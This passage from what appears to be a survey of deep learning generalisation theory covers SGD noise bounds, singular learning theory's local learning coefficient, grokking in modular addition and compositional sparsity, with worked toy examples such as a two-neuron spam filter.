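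The proof is sound, but it does not cover networks that fit every wrong label exactly, which is the case that made generalisation puzzling. An error in the reservoir never shrinks, so such a network has no error left there, and all the noise it memorised went through the signal channel. The learner in the linear example of harmless overfitting also fitted the noise completely, and the noise was harmless because it hardly affected new inputs.

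In an experiment with 20% wrong labels, Litman and Guo found both real structure and corrupted labels in the signal channel. To separate the two, a researcher has to add a measure of complexity, and the result depends on the measure chosen.

### Drift against diffusion

Litman and Guo rely on the small batches of stochastic gradient descent to deal with noise inside the signal channel. Each batch gives an average push plus a random fluctuation. Along a direction with real signal, the average pushes add up to what they call drift, which grows in proportion to the training time $T$. The fluctuations add up like a random walk, which they call diffusion. Training for 100 times as long multiplies the drift by 100 but the diffusion by only 10.

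Along a direction that contains only noise, the push would average zero over fresh data. With $n$ training examples, a push of about $1/\sqrt n$ remains, so with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$ the total effect on test outputs is at most about

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}}$$

The first noise term grows as fast as the signal, so longer training does not reduce it relative to the signal, although more data does.

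The $1/\sqrt n$ also depends on a stability assumption that replacing two training examples with fresh ones changes the gradient for either of the originals by no more than about $1/n$. A network that memorises wrong labels can violate this badly, because the gradient for a mislabelled email is close to zero if the network has memorised it but large if the email was never in the training set. The assumption therefore excludes much of the memorisation that the theory is supposed to explain.

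### Explaining a run and predicting one

Litman and Guo also prove that, with squared loss and infinitely small steps, the change in the test outputs is an exact linear function of the change in the training outputs. They checked this in a network whose features changed a lot. The kernel's difference from its original value peaked at 4.8 times the size of the original and settled at 2.4 times, whereas in the lazy limit it would stay close to zero. The calculated and actual changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165.

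However, a researcher can find the linear function only after training, because the calculation needs the whole training run, including how strongly each test output responded to the weights at every moment. The calculation therefore can't forecast the result of training, and it would work just as well for a network that generalised badly.

Litman and Guo show that the training record alone does not determine how a network's outputs change on test inputs. They take a network and add a term that is zero at every training input but not at some test input. The old and new networks have identical training outputs and gradients throughout training, but their outputs on that test input change differently.

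Assuming the network is smooth rules out such cases and gives a bound on test error. The bound gets tighter as the training examples get closer together, but in $d$ dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about $2^d$ times as many examples. In 20 dimensions, that is about a million times as many.

Their change to the training method is a better test of what the theory can predict. For each weight, they compare the average gradient $\mu$ over a batch of $b$ examples with the variance $\sigma^2$ between examples, and update the weight only if

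$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}$$

This holds exactly when the product of two different examples' gradients is positive on average, meaning that the gradients tend to push the weight in the same direction. For four examples, gradients of 3, 1, 2 and 2 move the weight, while gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −1 leave it where it is, although ordinary gradient descent would move it slightly in the second case.

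In practice, Litman and Guo use running averages and a softer cutoff. With their rule, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser. When they fine-tuned a language model on recorded preferences between answers, with 30% of the preferences reversed, the rule raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%.

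These results are useful, but they support the rule more than the theory behind it, because the idea of ignoring gradients on which examples disagree makes sense without a reservoir. The rule's guarantee also assumes fresh data at each step, but the division experiment reused its training examples.

### What a person could inspect

A direction in the signal channel is a pattern across the training outputs. For CIFAR-10, it is a list of 500,000 numbers, one for each combination of training image and class. A person could use the images with large values to see which examples the network learned together, and this might reveal something about the data. But the kernel adds up the effects of all the weights, so it does not show where in the network the learning happened.

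The kernel can still differ between networks that behave identically. For an email that contains only a link, the kernel value $K(x,x)$ is 1 for the prize detector and 5 for the mixed filter. A small training step on that email would therefore change the mixed filter's score five times as much. The values differ because a link activates both neurons in the mixed filter and neither in the prize detector, but no one could work that out from the two kernel values alone.

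## Singular learning theory

The prize detector and the mixed spam filter are the two ends of a continuous path through the space of weights, and every filter on that path computes the same function. For any $s$ from 0 to 1, let

$$h_1 = s\,x_1 + x_2 + 2s\,x_3, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 2x_3, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - s\,h_2 - \tfrac12$$

The filter is the prize detector at $s=0$, where it doesn't use its second neuron, and the mixed filter at $s=1$. For every value in between, the terms for links and unknown senders cancel, so the score is still $x_2-\tfrac12$. Larger networks have many more paths like this because neurons can be redundant in many ways.

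Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and any small change in the weights has a proportionate effect on the predictions. Neural networks break these conditions, which makes them singular. The usual measure of a regular model's complexity is half its number of weights. This would give 4½ for the nine-weight spam filter, but only four quantities affect the score anywhere on the path: the responses to links, prizes and unknown senders, and the threshold. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over more than twenty years to find a measure that also works for singular models.

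### Complexity as volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's measure to a single trained network. Let $w^*$ be a weight setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, where loss means the average over fresh data. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

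$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a good enough setting.

Suppose there are two weights, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is $a^2+b^2$, the good settings form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $a^2b^2$, they form a cross along the two axes, with area

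$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. The second loss arises when a network computes $abx$ and the right answer is always zero. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.000001 shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the cross only about sevenfold.

Near a minimum of a regular model with $d$ weights, the loss behaves like a sum of $d$ squares, so $\lambda=d/2$. If only four quantities affect the loss, as on the path between the spam filters, $\lambda=2$, assuming squared error on the scores and eight equally common kinds of message. Counting flat directions does not always give $\lambda$. A weight $a$ that affects the loss as $a^4$ adds ¼ to $\lambda$ instead of ½, although the loss is not flat in that direction.

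The coefficient also avoids the rescaling problem that affected sharpness. The two settings of $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ with sharpness 2 and about 100 both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of variables changes $\lambda$.

Exact learning coefficients are hard to calculate. Miki Aoyagi has found them for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinearity. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables, while *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds. Singularities do not always lower the coefficient as much as expected. Graziani (2026) studied unusual points in the set of functions that a polynomial network can compute in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of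 Exceptional Singularities*. The coefficient at these points is half the number of weights left after subtracting the architecture's symmetries.

### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every weight setting. After $n$ examples it has multiplied each probability by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average training loss, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The free energy $F_n$ of a region is the negative logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. Watanabe's formula for the region around $w^*$, which appeared earlier without its smaller terms, is

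$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{terms that stop growing}$$

The logarithm comes from the volume of parameter settings that remain probable. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ lose nearly all their probability. The rest have a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$.

Now suppose that one solution has $\lambda=2$ and another has $\lambda=10$ but a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. Ignoring the smaller terms, the learner is indifferent between them when

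$$0.001\,n = 8\log n$$

which happens near 91,000 examples. At 50,000 examples the simpler solution is nearly $10^{16}$ times as probable, but at 100,000 the more complex one is about 2,700 times as probable. The neglected terms can move the switch, however. If they favoured the simpler solution by 10, for example, the switch would come about 11,000 examples later.

Watanabe also proved that the average error of a Bayesian learner's predictions exceeds the lowest possible error by about $\lambda/n$. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the regular value of $\lambda$ would give an excess of 10 nats, far worse than guessing at random among ten classes. If $\lambda$ were 500, the excess would be 0.01 nats. A large network can therefore generalise well if its $\lambda$ is small, but the formula does not explain why training on photographs or text should lead to a small $\lambda$.

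### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume around a large network directly, so Lau and colleagues sample it. Starting from the trained weights, they take many small steps that combine the gradient of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average sampled loss} - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

If the sampled loss averages 0.02 above the starting loss with 50,000 examples, the estimated local learning coefficient is about 92. A simple solution gives a low estimate because perturbing its weights raises the loss only slightly.

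The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's exact values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all gave lower estimates and better test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss had reached zero. But nobody knows the true coefficient of a ResNet, so only comparisons between similar networks mean much.

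### Stages in training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate throughout training. They divided training into stages at the plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and structure. A language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads went through five stages.

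| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer heads learned to find an earlier use of the current token and copy what followed it |
| after 17,000 | No significant change found |

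The heads in the third and fourth stages form an induction circuit, a known circuit that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. It first learned to predict without using the examples and then to use them. In the next two stages, it got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones.

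Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions when they repeated the training from other random starts. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly. These results suggest that the estimate reflects real changes, but the experimenters chose what to measure inside each network and did not show that changes in the coefficient caused the changes in structure.

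The estimated coefficient also fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth. This is consistent with Watanabe's formula, since a lower coefficient with the same loss means a lower free energy, but the transitions the formula usually describes go from a simpler solution to a more accurate and more complex one. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero, which may have made other weights irrelevant. Hoogland and colleagues do not fully explain the decreases.

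### Larger models and mixed results

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to data compression. They prove that a sender and receiver who share a model can encode $n$ examples with an overhead of about $\lambda\log n$, compared with $\tfrac d2\log n$ for a regular model. A rougher argument gives the number of bits needed to store each weight if rounding may raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon$:

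$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

They tested the connection on checkpoints of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, measuring how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2 = 0.98$). They left some checkpoints out of the fit, and both quantities rose during training, so part of the correlation may reflect training time. The test is still a useful independent check on models whose true coefficients are unknown.

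Researchers have also applied the theory to grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as selection between regions of low loss. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among those the predicted relation was weak. In toy models of superposition, the direction of the relation depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

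### Simple for the network, or simple for us?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain generalisation because a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. His example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials. Its constant term is a single weight, the number multiplying $x$ is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for $x^4$. He claims that $x^4$ has a lower learning coefficient than a constant function, so learning would favour $x^4$ even though most people consider it more complicated.

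The example does not work as Skalse intended. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five terms, each term adds ½ to the coefficient whatever its value, so $\lambda=\tfrac52$ for every polynomial in the model. The multiplicity is 11 for a constant and 7 for $x^4$, which slightly favours the constant. But his general point is correct, as a model with one weight shows:

$$f(x) = (1+u^3)\,x^4$$

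At $u=0$ the model computes $x^4$. A small change in $u$ raises the squared error in proportion to $u^6$, so $\lambda=\tfrac16$. At $u=-1$ the model computes zero for every input, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The function $x^4$ has the smaller $\lambda$, so by this measure it is simpler than the zero function.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the papers by Lau, Hoogland and Urdshals, replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He wrote that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a given model, not how simple the function itself is. He thinks that, apart from some technical gaps, the theory comes close to explaining how models with too many weights can generalise at all. He agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his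 criticism.

Skalse expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks, but this is an assumption about the architecture, and the random-weight experiments try to test assumptions of this kind. Comparisons between architectures can mislead. In a side experiment by Lakkapragada, a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated coefficient than a small model that generalised.

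Skalse also objects that the theory concerns unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation. The $\lambda/n$ formula adds to classical theory by giving a rate that can be far better than the number of weights suggests. However, it doesn't specify how much data a network needs before that rate becomes accurate.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theorems describe how a Bayesian learner's beliefs change as it sees more examples, whereas engineers run gradient descent for more steps, often on the same examples. Murfet told Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that no rigorous argument yet connects the two. Small autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their inputs, jumped rapidly between ways of encoding the data under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Murfet also reported preliminary results in which GPT-2 Small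 went through stages similar to those of the 3-million-weight model. He trusts changes in the estimated coefficient more than its absolute value.

Skalse doesn't consider this gap serious, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like random sampling. The LeNet experiments, where training gave much higher accuracy than guess-and-check, are evidence against this. The starting weights are another difficulty, because in the difference-of-squares model, large and small starts led gradient descent to different solutions from the same data. Watanabe's formula puts the prior, its nearest equivalent to the starting weights, among the terms that stop growing as the data increases. Murfet suggested that those terms might still matter at realistic amounts of data, but he had not worked this out.

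### Is the singular limit the right one?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian picture but doubts that real networks reach the limit in which Watanabe's formula holds. That limit keeps the number of weights fixed while the amount of data grows without end. In the worst case, the data needed to reach it could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

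Small imperfections can also remove a singularity. Suppose the loss is

$$a^2 + \frac{b^2}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

with both weights between −1 and 1. Strictly, $\lambda=1$, because both weights matter. But with far fewer than a million examples, the learner can hardly detect the effect of $b$ and behaves as if $\lambda$ were ½. The exact coefficient is then the wrong guide to its behaviour.

This probably explains one of Lakkapragada's results. He fitted polynomials with degrees up to about 1,000 to inputs in a narrow range, and the estimates came out below the expected value of half the degree. The sampler probably treated nearly flat directions as completely flat. At $x=0.5$, for example, $x^{100}$ is smaller than $10^{-30}$. The highest-degree models also had more weights than the 500 training examples could determine. Lakkapragada suggested instead that different polynomials become identical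 on a limited range, but two different polynomials can never agree on a whole interval.

Vaintrob gives two examples. In some networks that learn modular addition, a mean-field calculation shows that the main part of the free energy depends on the whole distribution of the neurons' weights, not on any one singular point. His other example is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The theory makes a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks the singular values decline gradually, with no cutoff between the patterns that matter and those that don't. They fall roughly as $i^{-0.4}$, so the 100th is about 16% of the first and the 1,000th about 6%.

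He still values the measurements, since the estimated coefficient has tracked the length of the algorithm that networks learned for modular addition, but he objects to the claim that exact singularities explain such results. A measure with a fixed tolerance avoids some of the problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of nearby weights that keep a network's behaviour almost the same, and its method needs far fewer samples.

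### A bound for unfamiliar data

Watanabe's theory assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, which excludes the cases where a link detector would be exposed. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT* (AIT stands for algorithmic information theory), drops that assumption. Let $V$ be the total volume of the allowed weights, all equally probable at first. Let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of those settings whose predictions match those of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. A Bayesian learner's total loss over $n$ examples, in bits, is then at most

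$$\text{total loss of } w^* + n\varepsilon + \log_2\frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}$$

The proof is short. The learner's probability for the correct labels is an average over all weight settings. A fraction $V_\varepsilon/V$ of these settings assign those labels at least $2^{-n\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ assigns. Taking logarithms gives the bound, and no step depends on where the inputs came from.

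Bushnaq derives the same kind of bound for Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that averages over computer programs and that no computer can carry out in full. If a program is $K$ bits long, at least about $2^{-K}$ of all much longer programs begin with it and ignore the rest of their code, so the learner's loss is at most about $K$ bits more than that program's. Bushnaq also proves a version with limits on time and memory. For a network, the volume of weights plays the role of program length.

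With five possible values for each weight, about one setting in 15,625 gives the prize detector. If prizes determine spam, a Bayesian spam filter's total loss would therefore be at most 14 bits, even on kinds of message it had never seen. But this bound assumes that the filter keeps updating. After training on data where links and prizes always appear together, the filter may still give weight to both explanations, and it can correct itself once it receives the label of a message that mentions only a prize. A filter frozen after training could keep making the same mistake. The bound also limits only the total loss, not when it occurs, so the errors could come at a bad moment. A large bound guarantees little, since a million bits would allow a million predictions made by tossing a coin.

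The volume in Bushnaq's bound is smaller than the one in Watanabe's theory because the predictions must match on every input, not just on average. Nobody yet knows how much smaller it is in real networks. Bushnaq expects that a program could imitate any network with modest overhead. The reverse, that a network could imitate any program with similarly modest overhead, is probably false for some architectures, including plain polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he could not prove it. If it does, networks would inherit a bias towards short programs. Otherwise, they could be biased towards something quite different.

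### What one number leaves out

The prize detector, the mixed filter and every filter on the path between them have $\lambda=2$. Although the coefficient depends on the weights, here it does not distinguish the readable network from the unreadable one. It also does not distinguish the prize detector from the link detector when the data contain only the four kinds of training message, because the symmetry that makes the two detectors equally sharp also gives them equal coefficients.

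Researchers can get more detail by freezing most of the weights and measuring the coefficient for the rest, such as those of one attention head. They can also measure it on a particular kind of data. *Patterning* (2026) combines the coefficient with measurements of how a network's structure responds to changes in its training data. For the second neuron's three incoming weights, the restricted coefficient is 0 in the prize detector, where they have no effect, and 3/2 in the mixed filter, where all three matter. From these values, a researcher can tell that only the mixed filter uses the neuron, but not that the neuron mixes links with unknown senders or that subtracting it from the first neuron isolates prizes. The researcher also had to choose to measure a single neuron, which is the wrong part to measure in the mixed filter.

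## Whether networks that generalise contain separable parts

The mixed spam filter generalises perfectly, but its neurons do not match the facts it uses. Larger networks might be easier to reverse-engineer if whatever makes them generalise also divides their computation into separate parts. The most favourable evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later, often suddenly, begins to get new examples right. Researchers have reverse-engineered one such network almost completely.

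### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

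The finished network turns numbers into angles, which wrap round just as the sums do. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into the angles $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, stored as sines and cosines.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. For example, $\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$.
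3. For each possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. Add up these cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and choose the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because $14\times8=112$ is almost a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, and the right one scores 5.

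Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. To test the explanation, they removed every component of the output except those at the five key frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, so the removed components had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

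This decomposition meets the standard set in the first section, but it took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task.

### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training. They measured the loss when the output keeps only the five key frequencies. They also measured the training loss with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network relies on memorisation.

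For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them, although its test loss barely changed. The test loss dropped sharply only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The part of the network responsible for this sudden improvement had therefore formed gradually, before the test loss reflected it.

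These measures could not have forecast the jump, because the experimenters learned from the finished network which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen.

### Why the general circuit wins

The network switches from memorising to generalising even though both solutions fit the training data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that it switches because the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit, but the memorising circuit appears first because it is faster to learn.

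A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already handles it. Suppose, for illustration, that the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 600 however many examples there are, and the memorising circuit needs 0.3 per example. The memorising circuit then has the smaller total below 2,000 examples and the larger total above 2,000. Its total is 300 with 1,000 examples and 1,200 with 4,000.

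Varma and colleagues checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the general circuit. The weights needed for memorising grew with the amount of data, but those needed for the general circuit did not.

The account also predicted behaviour that nobody had reported. If a network that has generalised continues training on too few examples, it should go back to memorising. Networks did this in experiments, and, as predicted, the amount of data at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near that amount of data, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, and one of them reached a test accuracy of 83%.

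The argument for a theory of generalisation depends on explanations like this one, in which the same two circuits explain both how the network computes and why it generalises. But Nanda and colleagues had already found the general circuit by hand, not by looking for efficiency, and the theory then explained why training favoured it. Varma and colleagues expect larger tasks to involve many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies, which would make the competition between them much harder to follow.

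### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say their biggest limitation is relying on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect the implicit bias of gradient descent can play a similar role.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error is one reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. As in the maximum-margin results, a classifier that already fits its training data keeps making its scores larger. Once the right answer's score leads the others by about 17, the remaining loss rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and learning stalls. With a loss function that avoids this rounding, the networks grokked without any regularisation, even though their weights kept growing. Prieto and colleagues then removed the part of each training step that only enlarges the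 scores, and the networks generalised without a long delay.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking with growing weights and no weight decay. So grokking does not require the weights to shrink, but their size can still affect its timing. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues held the norm of all the weights fixed throughout training. Their networks grokked at norms from 15% below to 15% above the usual one, but raising the norm by 10% of its usual value roughly doubled the time to grok. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, altered the effect. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, which is larger when the weights are small because each step then changes them proportionally more.

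Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can occur without weight decay in a simple model. In their data, one weak feature of strength $\varepsilon$ always gives the right label, and many stronger features are unrelated to the label. The model quickly fits the training labels using the unrelated features, but takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to learn the reliable one. Strong enough weight decay prevents generalisation here, because it drives the weight on the reliable feature to zero.

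Test accuracy can jump suddenly after a long delay without any new part forming in the network. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) constructs models in which this happens although the features never change. Such a model learns some patterns much faster than others, as with the two similar emails in the section on wide networks. If the training loss depends mostly on fast patterns and the test answers depend on a slow one, test accuracy improves late. It also improves suddenly if the scores of many test examples cross the decision boundary at about the same time, even if each score changes smoothly. The evidence for parts in modular addition therefore comes from looking inside the network, not from the shape of the accuracy curve.

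### Could a theory have predicted the waves?

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the waves form in a two-layer network that adds modulo 23. A neuron has one incoming weight for each number, and any list of 23 weights is a constant plus waves of 11 frequencies. Each neuron therefore starts as a random mixture of all 11. During training, a frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if its waves in the incoming and outgoing weights line up. The leading frequency grows faster and faster, and by the end it is almost the only one left in that neuron. He, Wang and colleagues proved this for small starting weights and neurons that square their input, and they observed the same pattern in ReLU networks.

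Someone who knows the starting weights can therefore predict which frequency a neuron will keep. This comes closer than any other result so far to predicting a network's parts before training, but it relies on knowing that waves are what to track. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the existence of a compact solution does not prove that gradient descent will find it quickly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises an earlier analysis for assuming that waves are relevant, and tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

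Even here, a single neuron is too small a part to perform the addition. He and colleagues show that each neuron casts a biased vote, and that most of the biases cancel when neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases (the positions of their peaks). With equal numbers of neurons at every frequency, the score for answer $c$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac p2\,[c = a+b] + \frac p4\,[c = 2a] + \frac p4\,[c = 2b]$$

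where $p$ is the modulus, each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo $p$, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer 8 gets 10.5, while 6 and 10 get 4.75 and every other answer gets −1. A person who studied one neuron at a time would miss this cancellation, so the more useful part is a group of neurons.

### One algorithm or two?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argues that networks that generalise equally well on the same task can have different parts, which would mean that generalisation does not determine a network's parts. Nanda's algorithm, the Clock, adds two angles. Networks with a similar structure often used another method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. The method is weak when the two points are nearly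 opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the experimenters varied network width and attention strength. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Clock and Pizza networks differ in their details but share a more abstract method. This method is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treated all the neurons that form each learned representation as one unit and compared hundreds of circuits.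 They concluded that both kinds of network have representations of equivalent shape and implement the same algorithm. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which the numbers ended up arranged in a circle.

The two sides agree that networks reliably learn circles. They disagree about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm, and test accuracy cannot settle that. The description both sides accept may be enough to predict the network's answers to ordinary sums, but predicting which sums it is most likely to get wrong also requires knowing whether the network takes midpoints.

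### Programs made of small steps

Networks trained on tasks other than modular addition also appear to contain algorithms. In an image classifier, for example, detectors for wheels and windows may feed a detector for cars. Some researchers conjecture from such cases that training is a practical way to search for short programs built from simple steps. If so, a network would generalise because training had found a program like the one that produced the data, and the steps of that program would be the network's parts.

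The conjecture needs a definition of a program that applies to continuous weights. On the path from the prize detector to the mixed filter, the second neuron has no effect on the score when $s=0$ and a negligible effect when $s=0.000001$. By $s=1$ the filter clearly works differently, but any dividing line between the two programs would be arbitrary.

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, gives a more precise account of why small steps help. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from steps that each take at most $k$ inputs, where $k$ stays fixed however many inputs the whole function has. Without this structure, approximating a smooth function of $n$ inputs to within $\epsilon$ typically takes about $\epsilon^{-n/s}$ weights, where $s$ measures smoothness. With 1,000 inputs, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $s=1$, that is $10^{1000}$ weights. If each step takes two inputs, it is 100 times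 a factor for the number of steps.

Poggio also reports a proof that every function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built this way, because any efficient calculation can be broken into a manageable number of small operations. The proof concerns what networks can represent. It allows the number of layers to grow with the problem, whereas the definition of compositional sparsity fixes that number.

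Small steps can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a function of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs takes 1,000 steps, each combining two earlier values. There are 16 ways to combine two values and fewer than 2,000 choices for each value, so each step takes about 26 bits to describe and the whole function about 26,000. By the Occam bound, about 180,000 examples, out of $2^{1000}$ possible inputs, are enough to guarantee an error below 10% for any such function that fits them all.

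The learner still has to find a function that fits. Suppose the right label depends on whether an odd number of ten particular facts are true. A network that checks nine of the ten is right exactly half the time, the same as one that checks none. Accuracy doesn't improve until the network checks all ten, so gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow. Encryption is also hard to learn, even though computers do it in many small, efficient steps, because designers choose those steps so that nobody can recover them from examples.

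Poggio's result on learning avoids this problem by assuming that the data show how the individual steps work, whereas ordinary labels give only the final answer. He suggests that predicting text one token at a time supplies some of the missing information, and notes that training often needs a dense, overparameterised network to find the sparse solution. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) also lists learnability and optimisation as open problems. The theorems therefore show that a network made of small steps exists for a very wide range of tasks, but not that training produces one.

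Poggio predicts that engineers should be able to remove most of the weights from a trained transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, with little loss of accuracy. He cites reports of language models that still work well after losing up to 99% of their weights. If this holds widely, researchers will have far fewer connections to study, but they will still have to work out what the remaining ones do.

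### Good outputs from disorganised networks

Kumar and others (2025) show that a network can perform well without cleanly separated parts. They compared pairs of small networks that drew the same picture. One network in each pair had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and bred new ones from them. The other learned to copy the finished picture through gradient descent.

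The evolved networks were much better organised. In one that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained copy, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and others call disorganised representations like this fractured and entangled, because the network splits one idea across unrelated pieces and mixes separate ideas together.

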